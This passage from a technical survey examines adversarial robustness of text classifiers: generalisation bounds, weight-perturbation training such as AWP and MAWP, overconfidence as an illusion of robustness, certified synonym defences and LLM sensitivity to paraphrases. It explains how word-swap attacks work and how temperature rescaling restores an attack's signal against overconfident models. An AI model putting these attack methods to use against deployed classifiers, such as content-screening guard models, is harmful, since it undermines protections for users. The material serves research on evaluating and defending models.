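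The study found that sharpness measured over larger weight changes often predicted the ordinary gap between test and training loss much better than curvature at a single point did. It also found that a quantity can be worth penalising in training without being a good predictor across models. The weight norm, which weight decay penalises, is an example, because rescaling a network's layers can change the norm without changing the network's answers. AWP could likewise help even where flatness predicts little. The study concerns only this gap, not accuracy under attack.

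When a network runs on noisy hardware, the noise in the bound is physically present. Jacobson and colleagues derive a PAC-Bayes bound for this case and point out that the best amount of noise in training need not equal the amount in use. More training noise raises the expected training loss but lowers the term that depends on $\|w\|^2/\sigma^2$. When the second effect is larger, training with more noise than the hardware will produce gives a tighter bound.

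### Rademacher complexity

The second route needs no prior. It asks how well a whole class of networks could fit pure chance. Toss a fair coin for each of the $n$ training examples. Let $H$ be the examples that come up heads and $T$ those that come up tails, and write $\ell_i(f)$ for the loss of network $f$ on example $i$. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal{F}$ is

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{tosses}}\Big[\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\Big(\sum_{i\in H}\ell_i(f) - \sum_{i\in T}\ell_i(f)\Big)\Big]$$

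If the class contains a single network, heads and tails cancel on average and the complexity is zero. If for every sequence of tosses the class has some network with a loss of 1 on exactly the heads and 0 on the tails, the complexity is 1/2. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard theorem says that with probability at least $1-q$, every network in the class satisfies

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + 2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/q)}{2n}}$$

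In the second example, the middle term is 1, so the bound is vacuous. Because the class can fit any pattern, a good fit to the training data is no reason to expect good performance on new data.

### A loss that allows for weight changes

Tsai and colleagues apply this theorem to a network whose weights may change after training. Suppose every weight in layer $N$ can move by up to $\epsilon$. The exact worst-case loss is too hard to compute, so they replace it with an upper bound, a surrogate loss built from their margin theorems. Let $R(W)$ be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of $W$, as before, and $C(W)$ the largest such sum in any column. Between any two classes, the difference in scores can change by at most

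$$\Psi(x) = 2\epsilon\, \max_k \|w_k\|_1 \prod_{m<N} C(W_m) \prod_{N<m<L} R(W_m)\; \|x\|_1$$

where $w_k$ is the last layer's row for class $k$. The column sums limit how large the input to layer $N$ can be, and the row sums limit how much the later hidden layers can magnify the error.

The surrogate loss subtracts $\Psi$ from the margin, then equals 1 if the result is zero or less, 0 if the result is at least some threshold $t$, and falls linearly in between. In the network with two identity layers and the input $(2,1)$, the margin is 1 and $\Psi = 6\epsilon$ for a change in the first layer. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $t = 0.5$, a margin of 0.4 remains and the surrogate loss is $1 - 0.4/0.5 = 0.2$. No change of that size can flip the answer, so the true worst-case loss is zero and the surrogate overestimates it.

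Their Theorem 4 then limits the probability that, for a new input, some allowed weight change causes a wrong answer:

$$\Pr\big[\text{some change breaks } x\big] \;\le\; \widehat{E} + \frac{1}{t}\big(A + B\big) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/q)}{2n}}$$

$\widehat{E}$ is the share of training examples whose margin is at most $t+\Psi$. The term $A$ is the complexity of ordinary training, taken from earlier work by Peter Bartlett and colleagues:

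$$A = \frac{4}{n^{3/2}} + \frac{60\ln(n)\ln(2d_{\max})}{n}\,\|X\|_F \prod_{h} s_h\Big(\sum_j (b_j/s_j)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

Here $s_h$ limits the factor by which layer $h$ can lengthen a vector, $b_h$ limits the summed lengths of its rows, $d_{\max}$ is the width of the widest layer (counting the input), and $\|X\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. Allowing for weight changes adds

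$$B = \frac{2\epsilon}{n}\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\Big(\prod_{m<N} C(W_m)\prod_{m>N} R(W_m)\Big)\sqrt{\sum_i \|x_i\|_1^2}$$

This extra term grows in proportion to $\epsilon$ and to the product of the norms of all the other layers. In a four-layer network, doubling those three norms makes it eight times as large. (The standard theorem puts a 2 in front of the complexity, which seems to have got lost on the way to Theorem 4. It does not affect the conclusions.)

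Like the margin theorems, Theorem 4 limits errors caused by changes to the weights rather than the text, so even a tight version would not cover synonym swaps. AWP's bound concerns changes to the input and uses weight noise only in the proof.

### Training with the bound

The theory suggests a training loss with three parts:

$$\ell^* = \ell_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,\max_{y'\ne y}\eta_{y'} + \mu \sum_{m}\big(R(W_m)+C(W_m)\big)$$

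The second part penalises $\eta_{y'}$, which according to the margin theorems is the most that weight changes can shift the scores in favour of a wrong class $y'$. The third part keeps the norms in Theorem 4 small. No attack runs during training, so the time per epoch rose only from 5.1 to 6.7 seconds.

Tsai and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST with a four-layer network of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. They attacked the weights instead of the input, using 200 steps of PGD and changing each weight by at most $\epsilon$. The area under the curve of accuracy against $\epsilon$ was about twice as large for the best combination of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ as for ordinary training. Either penalty alone also helped, but less.

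They compared the loss with direct adversarial training on the weights, which runs the attack itself during training. Both methods trained with changes of up to 0.01 per weight. Accuracy under the weight attack, in per cent, was:

| Largest change per weight in the test | Ordinary training | Three-part loss | Direct adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3 | 80.3 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 19.0 | 50.2 | 12 |
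| 0.01 | 9.7 | 39.8 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 8.9 | 39.6 | 12 |

Direct adversarial training never exceeded 14% accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten digits. It did no better under the smallest attack, so the network had probably not learned the task at all. The size of the weight change is a more likely cause than the one Tsai and colleagues give, which is that the method's minimisation and maximisation act on the same weights. SAM and AWP also do this, and they train well. At common starting values, a change of 0.01 is between a fifth and a half of a typical first-layer weight, at least 40 times AWP's standard relative size.

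Accuracy with the three-part loss also, oddly, hardly changes when the attacker's allowance rises from 0.008 to 0.02. The attack may have failed to find the most damaging perturbations within the larger allowance, so the true worst-case accuracy could be lower.

Rounding the weights tests robustness without relying on an attack. With 2 bits per weight, the ordinary network lost 85.1 points of accuracy and the network trained with the three-part loss lost 28.7. Such coarse rounding can move a weight by far more than the 0.01 used in training, so the theorems do not guarantee this result, but it is the most practical one in the paper. On CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, one setting raised accuracy under weight changes of 0.001 from 13.1% to 38.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 58.7% to 42.7%.

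The evidence for Theorem 4 itself is weaker. In a separate experiment with only 1,000 training images, a larger $\mu$ reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under the weight attack, as the theorem suggests. But test accuracy under weight changes of 0.001 rose from 67.9% without the norm penalty to 75.1% at the best $\mu$, then fell to about 72%. Replacing the norm penalty with ordinary weight decay gave 74.7%, although Tsai and colleagues conclude that only their own loss helps.

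Chance could explain much of this. With the norm penalty switched off, all three versions of the experiment should train the same network, but its accuracy under changes of 0.002 was 55.1%, 52.9% and 43.5% across the three. Tsai and colleagues state that they did not measure the effect of different random starting points.

### Whether the bounds are non-vacuous

Researchers usually call a bound on an error rate non-vacuous if it is below 1. Tsai and colleagues claim that their bounds are non-vacuous, but they use the word differently and give no value for the bound. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had shown in 2019 that several norm-based bounds grow as the training set grows, even though the test error falls. Tsai and colleagues plot the norm products from two such bounds and find that, with their loss, the products fall along with the test error.

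A falling norm product does not establish much, because smaller weights also mean smaller margins. Neyshabur and colleagues made this point about comparing norms. In Theorem 4, the threshold $t$ serves as the margin, and we can calculate how small the bound can get.

If the bound is to be below 1, at least one training image must have a margin above $t$. No margin can exceed $\sqrt{2}\,\prod_h s_h$ times the length of the image, so $t$ must be smaller than that. When $A$ is divided by $t$, the product of the $s_h$ then cancels. Each ratio $b_j/s_j$ is at least 1 at best, so for a network with $L$ layers,

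$$\frac{A}{t} \;>\; \frac{60\ln(n)\ln(2d_{\max})}{\sqrt{2}\;n}\; L^{3/2}\; \frac{\|X\|_F}{\max_i\|x_i\|}$$

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. Even if the longest image were completely white, which would make it about three times as long as a typical one, the right side would be about 37 for a four-layer network. With 1,000 training images, it would be about 180. No choice of weights can bring the bound in Theorem 4 below 1 here, and penalising the norms cannot help because they have cancelled. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about these networks, though it may still suggest a useful penalty.

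### Newer bounds for adversarial training and transformers

Recent PAC-Bayes work tries to bound the error of the trained network itself instead of its noisy copies. *S2O* (2026), a study of adversarial training, builds on a result that allows this if random noise on the weights, with probability at least one half, changes every score by less than a quarter of the required margin. The proof then needs a limit on how far weight noise can move the scores. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the usual limit, which multiplies the norms of all the layers by

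$$\sum_l \frac{\|U_l\|}{\|W_l\|}$$

where $U_l$ is the noise in layer $l$. These ratios are relative perturbation sizes, one for each layer, just like the limits in AWP. The paper objects that noise of equal size on every weight treats all weights as equally sensitive, so the bound cannot tell sharp directions from flat ones.

The same limit also applies to changed inputs. The bound then contains the size of an input plus the size of the attack, a sum that *S2O* notes is hard to reduce by training. The study therefore tries to improve the bound through the statistics of the weights. The training error in such bounds is also stricter than in ordinary ones, because it counts an example as correct only if the network classifies the whole ball around it correctly. This requirement is reasonable for small changes to pixels. For text, however, a ball large enough to contain a word's synonyms would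 also contain many unrelated words, and a classifier that gave the same answer for all of them would be ignoring the text.

The theory is less developed for transformers. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) includes a proof that tracks a perturbation through the model's softmax step, where each output depends on all the inputs. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) bounds a trained transformer's generalisation gap without using weight noise, from spectral properties of its weight matrices that can be computed after training. No one seems to have published a weight-perturbation bound on a transformer's error under word substitution.

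## When overconfidence passes for robustness

An attack such as TextFooler has no signal to guide its search if the classifier gives its predicted class a probability of almost exactly 1 on nearly every text. The search then often fails, even when some combination of word swaps would change the prediction. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) call this an illusion of robustness in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They found that gradient normalisation, which rescales each training gradient to a fixed length, can triple a text classifier's accuracy under attack without making the classifier harder to fool. MAWP's last update step also uses a normalised gradient.

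### How the signal disappears

Take the review from the TextFooler example, "A tender film with superb acting". Suppose that a second classifier gives the same answers as the first, but with scores 40 times as large. The score for "negative" stays at 0. TextFooler's trial swaps would then produce these results:

| Text sent to the classifier | Score for "positive" | Recorded probability |
|---|---|---|
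| A tender film with superb acting | 110 | 1 |
| A tender film with excellent acting | 118 | 1 |
| A tender film with splendid acting | 80 | 1 |
| A tender film with grand acting | 28 | 1 |
| A gentle film with superb acting | 105 | 1 |
| A soft film with superb acting | 76 | 1 |
| A fond film with superb acting | 67 | 1 |

A margin of 28 puts the probability less than a trillionth below 1. Classifiers usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a difference from 1 that small, so the recorded probability is exactly 1 whenever the margin exceeds about 17. No word swap then appears to lower the probability, and the attack makes no progress.

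An attacker who has the scores can recover the signal by dividing them all by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_T(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_c(x)/T)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{c'}(x)/T)}$$

With $T = 40$, the search goes as it did against the first classifier:

| Text sent to the classifier | Score divided by 40 | Recorded probability |
|---|---|---|
| A tender film with superb acting | 2.75 | 0.94 |
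| A tender film with excellent acting | 2.95 | 0.95 |
| A tender film with splendid acting | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| A tender film with grand acting | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| A gentle film with grand acting | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| A soft film with grand acting | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| A fond film with grand acting | −0.38 | 0.41 |

"A soft film with grand acting" also fools the second classifier without rescaling, where the score is −6, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which one is highest. The attacker needs the rescaled copy only to find the altered text, which can then be sent to the real classifier.

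Rounding probably explains most of the effect when there are only two categories. Changing the temperature then doesn't change how the texts rank by probability, so with exact arithmetic the attack would rank possible swaps in the same order at every temperature. Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's ranking of the words in each Rotten Tomatoes review for an ordinary model and for a copy with enlarged scores. The average correlation was only 0.29, and they describe the signal as noisy. Without rounding, the two rankings would have been identical.

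### The gains that calibration removed

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Raina and colleagues calibrated each model by choosing the temperature that gave the lowest loss on a labelled validation set. They then attacked the calibrated copy and tested the altered texts on the original model. The table shows their results for DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes. The last two columns give accuracy under TextFooler, and all figures are in per cent.

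| Training | Average confidence on clean texts | Attack on the model as it is | Attack on a calibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 17.82 | 17.80 |
| Ordinary, scores enlarged afterwards | 99.98 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PGD | 97.6 | 19.92 | 19.90 |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 58.02 | 17.73 |

The second row is the clearest case, because enlarging the scores changes none of the model's answers but triples its measured robustness. PGD with gradient normalisation looked even more robust, but after calibration it did no better than ordinary training. Calibration hardly affected the two models trained without normalisation, so overconfidence does not explain the two-point gain from PGD alone.

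Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation by studying DDi-AT, a newer method that combines several attacks on each text to find a better direction for the weight update. DDi-AT's accuracy under TextFooler was 56.54%, but only 18.36% after calibration. When they removed the normalisation, average confidence fell from 99.97% to 96.98%, and the same change had a similar effect on ordinary training. Gradient clipping, which shortens a gradient only when it exceeds a set length, did not cause overconfidence.

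Like MAWP's extra step, a normalised gradient keeps pushing the scores apart at full strength after the model has become confident, because normalising each batch separately gives easy batches the same weight as hard ones. Adam's own scaling does not have this effect (Raina and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam). Adam's running average of gradient sizes changes slowly, so a batch with hardly any loss produces only a short step.

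Extreme underconfidence can also hide the signal. Shrinking the scores until the average probability was 50.00007% raised accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, from 20.11% to 32.18%. Ordinary calibration did not undo this, but searching directly for the temperature at which the attack succeeded most often brought accuracy back down to 21.98%.

Testing a model on texts altered to fool another model is a weaker check. When Raina and colleagues tested the DDi-AT model on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary DeBERTa, its accuracy was still 52.47%. Different models often fail on different word swaps, so a high score on such a test does not rule out an illusion of robustness.

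Some of the paper's other figures are less dependable. For ASCC, the scores with normalisation after calibration, and their spread across runs, match those without normalisation to the second decimal under all four attacks. Two separately trained sets of models are very unlikely to agree so closely. The figures for PGD and ordinary training do not have this problem.

### Training at a high temperature

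If an attacker can remove the benefit of large scores by rescaling them, a defender might try to build the effect into the rest of the network. Raina and colleagues divided the scores by 200 during training, so the network had to learn scores that were much further apart to reach a low loss.

In use, without the division, this model had 56.62% accuracy under TextFooler. Calibration lowered that to 26.83%, eight points above the 18.79% of the same model trained at a temperature of 1. Accuracy on clean texts fell by one point. Most of the apparent gain was therefore illusory, but a useful part remained. Under the other attacks, the gains after calibration ranged from 3 to 14 points.

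Raina and colleagues' explanation, that scores further apart are harder to reverse, cannot be complete. If training had only multiplied every score by a constant, calibration would have removed the whole gain in robustness. The high temperature must also have changed how much a word swap moves the scores relative to their usual size. Raina and colleagues leave the reason for this change to later work.

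The gain also depends on the dataset. On AG News with the full training set, a temperature of 20 lowered calibrated accuracy from 29.46% to 23.50%. With about a tenth of the training texts, the same temperature raised it from 32.33% to 38.33%. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports very large gains from high training temperatures against gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. Such gains also need to be measured after calibration, which removed more than three quarters of the gain on Rotten Tomatoes.

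### A benchmark without calibration

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared seven existing defences on six datasets, and attacked every text in the test sets instead of a sample. PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT shift the word vectors during training, and Flooding-X is a version of flooding. Two further methods use label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the correct class, in a standard and an adversarial form. The seventh, TTSO, is the high-temperature training of Raina and colleagues, here with a temperature of 10. None of the seven perturbs weights. Accuracy under TextFooler with default settings, in per cent, was:

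| Defence | BERT, SST-2 | DeBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59 | 9.94 |
| PGD | 8.73 | 5.35 |
| FreeLB | 8.57 | 8.63 |
| TA-VAT | 10.71 | 10.60 |
| Flooding-X | 11.64 | 6.66 |
| Label smoothing | 12.25 | 17.45 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.54 | 17.92 |
| TTSO | 41.63 | 47.84 |

Word-vector training gained at most four points on these two datasets and sometimes made the model worse, while the temperature method gained 35 points or more. Wang and Lin credit the temperature method with counteracting the illusion of robustness, yet they describe no calibration before the attacks. In Raina and colleagues' experiments with the same model, dataset and training temperature, accuracy under TextFooler after calibration was 23.23%, compared with 18.79% at a temperature of 1. The gain was about four points, whereas Wang and Lin report 38. The two groups trained their models somewhat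 differently, but most of the 38 points would probably disappear after calibration.

Wang and Lin also propose a variant, TTSO++, which adds half the entropy of the model's prediction to the temperature. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With two categories it is at most 0.69, so TTSO++ raises the temperature from 10 to at most 10.35, or by 3.5%. TTSO++ beat TTSO by one to four points under TextFooler in most comparisons, but chance may account for much of that gain, because the change in temperature is so small and Wang and Lin don't report how much results vary between runs.

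### Does overconfidence explain MAWP's gains?

MAWP's normalised step could in principle have the same effect as gradient normalisation. Xu and colleagues do not report their models' probabilities or calibration, and no one seems to have tested a calibrated copy of a MAWP-trained model since, so we can only infer whether the gains are real.

Several published results fit either overconfidence or real resistance to synonyms. MAWP's lead was largest against attackers without limits, grew over many epochs and came with more queries. An attacker without limits usually defeats an ordinary model by accumulating small drops in probability, which it cannot do if an overconfident model makes every swap appear to have no effect. Normalised steps also take time to enlarge the scores, which fits a lead that grew over many epochs. A model that really resisted synonyms would produce the same three results,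 because it would need more swaps before it failed, could improve with training, and would make the attacker search longer.

The query counts under TextBugger help separate the two explanations. If an attack accepts damaging swaps but still fails, the text drifts away from the original, and TextBugger's similarity limit rules out more of the remaining candidates, so the search ends early. If the attack finds no swap worth keeping, the text doesn't change and the search tries nearly every candidate. A failed search should therefore use more queries when the signal is missing than when the model is robust. The published counts follow this pattern. Each row compares a defence with the undefended model in the same experiment, under TextBugger with default settings.

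| Experiment | Defence | Gain in accuracy, points | Change in queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin, RoBERTa on SST-2 | Adversarial label smoothing | 21.0 | +13% |
| Wang and Lin, RoBERTa on SST-2 | TTSO | 25.3 | +135% |
| Xu and colleagues, BERT on SST-2 | FreeLB-AWP | 7.6 | +3% |
| Xu and colleagues, BERT on SST-2 | MAWP | 15.1 | +68% |
| Xu and colleagues, BERT on AG News | FreeLB-AWP | 20.3 | 0% |
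| Xu and colleagues, BERT on AG News | MAWP | 20.2 | 0% |

Label smoothing and FreeLB-AWP raised accuracy by about 20 points with few or no extra queries. TTSO, which probably made the model overconfident, more than doubled the number of queries. On SST-2, MAWP's results look more like TTSO's. On AG News, MAWP gained nothing over FreeLB-AWP, and its query count did not rise either. The IMDB results are less clear, because FreeLB-AWP also increased the number of queries there, by 35%, while raising accuracy by ten points.

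This pattern is indirect evidence, but it makes overconfidence a serious possibility on SST-2. The same pattern could appear if a model were so insensitive to most synonyms that few of them lowered the probability. However, even a robust model's probability usually changes a little when a word is replaced, and the attack keeps the most damaging of several candidates for each word. At least one candidate will therefore normally lower the probability, unless rounding hides the difference.

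MAWP's extra step is probably large enough to matter if its cap is relative to the size of the weights. Two thousand steps of length 0.004, about one pass over SST-2, add up to 8 if they all point the same way. A text with a margin of 5 would then reach the rounding point of 17 if its margin rose by 1.5 per unit of weight movement. For comparison, Evans and Tanner estimated a slope of 564 for the scores of a ResNet-18. If the cap is an absolute length, two thousand steps in the same direction add up to only 0.04, and the margin would have to rise by 300 per unit.

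The explanation is also open to doubt. The illusion can be very large on AG News, where enlarging the scores of ordinary DeBERTa raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79%. If MAWP's normalised step made models overconfident in general, MAWP should have had a large lead there too.

A more thorough search over word vectors may also prevent the problem. In one set of experiments, Raina and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps and starting points in DDi-AT, with gradient normalisation throughout. Accuracy under PWWS was:

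| Attacks per text in training | PGD steps per attack | Attack on the model as it is | Attack on a calibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 61.07 | 23.08 |
| 3 | 5 | 55.53 | 31.08 |
| 3 | 7 | 40.06 | 31.21 |
| 5 | 7 | 31.68 | 29.92 |

With the most thorough search, the illusion of robustness almost disappeared, and the model was more robust after calibration. MAWP takes ten steps on the word vectors, which might limit its scores, but results in some of these settings varied by ten points or more between runs.

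### Evidence from images

The criticism of MAWP does not apply to AWP. Both AWP and SAM divide a gradient by its length only to set the size of the temporary weight change, and they do not rescale the gradient that updates the weights. AWP's gains on images also held under AutoAttack, though they were at most about three points. One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses a loss that is unaffected by the overall size of the scores, so enlarged scores alone could hardly have produced those gains.

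SAM even appears to reduce overconfidence. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 with SAM and with ordinary gradient descent. The ordinary model's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the SAM model's was close to it. For a single example, and under a condition on the curvature of the loss, they prove that

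$$L(w+v) \;\ge\; L(w) - \lambda H(p) + H(\tilde p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p} > 1$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct class at the current weights, $\tilde p$ is the lower probability after SAM's worst-case weight change $v$, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. $H(p)$ is largest at one half and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1. Reducing the left side therefore pushes the model to keep $H(p)$ high by avoiding extreme probabilities. This pressure is strongest late in training, when a normalised descent step would increase confidence most.

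In MAWP, the weight changes inside the loop should restrain confidence, while the subtraction at the end of each batch should increase it. The results for SAM make overconfidence a less likely explanation for SAM's gain on DistilBERT, although no one seems to have checked that model's calibration under attack either.

Robust training tends to make models less overconfident. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) finds this trend across many adversarially trained image classifiers. In text, *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models, which screen text for harmful content, to give the same answer to paraphrases. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by up to 40%, although this was not a goal of the training. An overconfident model that scores well under attack is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

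### A test that would decide

The most direct test would attack calibrated copies of MAWP and the models it beat. A researcher would train FreeLB++, FreeLB-AWP, full MAWP and MAWP without the final subtraction on SST-2 and IMDB, each from several random starting points, then record the margins and the share of texts whose probability rounds to exactly 1 before any attack. If almost no texts have a probability that rounds to 1, rounding cannot explain the longer searches.

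Next, the researcher would fit a temperature for each model on validation texts, attack the calibrated copy and test the original on the altered texts. The attack should run both with and without the usual limits, and on the whole test set to reduce chance variation. If MAWP fell to the level of FreeLB-AWP after calibration, its lead would not have reflected real robustness. If the lead survived calibration but disappeared without the final subtraction, that step would have added real robustness by some means other than increasing the scores. If the lead survived without the subtraction too, the weight changes inside the loop would be the more likely cause.

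With two categories, an even simpler check is to have the attack rank swaps by the margin instead of the probability. This needs no temperature, since the margin does not round to a constant as it grows. Both checks need access to the scores. An attacker who sees only rounded probabilities could not rescale them, so an overconfident model might withstand that attacker, but the harmful swaps would still work for anyone who found them another way.

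Current evaluation practice covers parts of this problem. The limits that Li and colleagues recommend keep an attack from making a model look weaker than it is. Calibration keeps a model from looking stronger than it is, and Raina and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for every robustness test. Wang and Lin evaluate on whole test sets, but use the attacks' default settings. No widely used benchmark for word substitution seems to require the limits, calibration and whole test sets together.

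*JevAdvBench* (2026), the nearest newer standard, covers a different kind of system. It tests Jev, a model trained to make decisions with calibrated confidence, against an attacker who writes the description of the situation. It attacks only questions that the model answered correctly and allows for answers that vary from run to run. During the attack, it also tests the confidence gate, which makes the model abstain when its confidence is too low. Developers usually test such gates on harmless inputs, where no attacker has tried to produce a confident wrong answer.

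## Other attacks, training cost and larger language models

Xu and colleagues tested MAWP only on BERT, using English classification tasks and mostly word-swap attacks. The method takes about twenty times as much computation per batch as ordinary fine-tuning. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that careful synonym swaps barely reduce the accuracy of some current large language models, while typing errors reduce it by several points. No one seems to have tested weight perturbation as a defence against either in these models.

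### Misspellings, insertions and deletions

Xu and colleagues list adding, deleting and modifying characters or words among the attacks they have yet to study. Their TextBugger results give some evidence on character changes, because that attack misspells words as well as swapping them. On SST-2 with the usual limits, MAWP's lead over FreeLB-AWP was 2.5 points under TextBugger and 6.1 under TextFooler. On IMDB, it was 11.1 points under TextBugger and 9.2 under TextFooler. The results don't separate successful misspellings from successful swaps, so they don't show how well MAWP resists misspellings alone.

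MAWP may protect less against misspellings, because BERT splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, each with its own vector. If someone types "suprb" for "superb", one vector may become three, and every later word moves two places along. MAWP's training shifts the vectors in a sequence but keeps its length the same, so no shift, however large, can reproduce this change. Word swaps can cause the same problem, since some rare synonyms also split into several pieces.

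### Guarantees for a known list of synonyms

Certified defences prove that no combination of allowed swaps can change the answer. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues did this by drawing a box around the vectors of each word's synonyms and computing the range of scores that the boxes could produce. For example, a simple classifier might add up one number per word and answer "positive" if the total is above zero. If "superb" and its synonyms contribute between 0.4 and 2.0, "tender" and its synonyms between −0.3 and 0.9, and the other words 0.3, the total cannot fall below 0.4. The two ranges therefore prove that the answer stays "positive" for every combination of synonyms, without testing each one. In a deep network the ranges widen at each layer, so the model has to be trained to keep them narrow. On IMDB, models trained this way kept 75% accuracy under a search restricted to the list, compared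 with 8% for ordinary models and 35% for models trained on extra texts with swapped synonyms.

SAFER, which Mao Ye and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only the model's outputs, so it works with BERT. It makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces words with synonyms and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. The guarantee comes from the overlap between synonym sets. If the sets for "superb" and "grand" are equally large and share 90% of their words, swapping one for the other can change each category's share of the vote by at most 10 points. Two such swaps can change it by at most $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19 points. A text with 80% of the votes for "positive" therefore keeps that label after two swaps, because "positive" still has at least 61%. After four swaps the limit is 34 points, so the guarantee no longer holds.

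Xu and colleagues object that these methods assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. A fixed list may miss substitutes that BERT-Attack generates. Although MAWP needs no list, its lead over FreeLB-AWP with the usual limits was smaller under BERT-Attack than under TextFooler. Under BERT-Attack, it led by 3.6 points on SST-2 and 5.7 on IMDB. With BERT-Attack's default settings on IMDB, MAWP scored only 15.9%, a lead of 2.4 points.

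Certified defences therefore suit a developer who can list the word swaps that matter. A longer list covers more attackers but makes the guarantee harder to obtain.

### Swaps that change the meaning

In 2020, John Morris and colleagues examined texts altered by TextFooler and a genetic-algorithm attack. The changes often failed to preserve the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the group tightened the similarity limits to match human judgements and added a grammar check, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

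Salijona Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people in 2023 about texts produced by several word-based attacks. They concluded that the attacks are impractical where people read the text, and that smaller studies had overestimated the attacks' success. An automatic filter that no one supervises is still vulnerable to these attacks.

Swaps that change the meaning also distort comparisons between defences, because a model gets undeserved credit for resisting them. On SST-2 with default settings, TextFooler lowers plain BERT's accuracy by 80.5 points and MAWP's by 60.7. If a third of the successful alterations change the meaning and the attacker can find no valid replacement for them, discarding them would raise accuracy under attack to about 39% for plain BERT and about 52% for MAWP. MAWP's gain would then shrink from 19.5 points to 13. A third is only an illustration, but whatever share of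 the successful attacks is discarded, the gain shrinks by the same proportion. The four limits used in the MAWP experiments remove some of these swaps, but the results include no human check of the remaining texts.

### Twenty gradients per batch

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that MAWP takes longer to train but don't report the training time. Counting gradient computations gives a rough comparison. Each of MAWP's ten steps requires two gradient computations. FAT's two are one for the attack and one for the update. The three epochs for ordinary fine-tuning are a common choice for BERT.

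| Training | Gradients per batch | Epochs | Gradients per training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| FAT | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| FreeLB++ with ten steps | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| MAWP with ten steps | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| MAWP with ten steps | 20 | 40 | 800 |

MAWP began to clearly outperform the other methods on SST-2 after about ten epochs, when it had used 67 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment's full 40 epochs take 267 times as much. This is practical for BERT and a dataset of short sentences, but a serious obstacle for a model a hundred times larger. FAT had larger reported gains on IMDB and needs less than a third as many gradients as ten epochs of MAWP.

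MAWP could probably be trained with less computation. The second gradient of each step and the first gradient of the next use the same weights, and the word vectors move only slightly between the two. Reusing the earlier gradient to choose the next weight move would reduce the number of gradient computations from twenty to eleven. The direction of the move would be slightly out of date, and only an experiment could show whether that matters.

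### How current models respond to synonyms

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *SALMAN* that word-level attacks are often enough to expose weaknesses in small models, whereas large models can often adapt to such simple changes. Recent measurements only partly support this.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should leave the correct answers unchanged. GPT-4o reworded each question to produce the lexical paraphrases. Three people rated the paraphrases' quality, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The typing errors were severe, since each word had a 50% chance of containing one. The table shows average accuracy in per cent and the loss in percentage points.

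| Model | Original accuracy | Lexical paraphrase | Typing errors | Stop words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 0.08 | 4.28 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 4.83 | 9.32 | 8.34 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 0.45 | 7.54 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 0.20 | 8.50 | 5.94 |

Rewording hardly affected three of these four models. GPT-5 did lose points, but this may have little to do with synonyms, because it also lost about four points when the prompt assigned it a persona and 3.7 when extra spaces surrounded the punctuation. Each figure comes from a single run, so other differences between the runs may also have contributed. Romanou and colleagues add that a paraphrase written by one language model may be easier for another to process, which would make the models seem less sensitive to rewording than they are.

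Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They used Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms and tested 23 models. On MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions, accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 when only the sentence structure changed.

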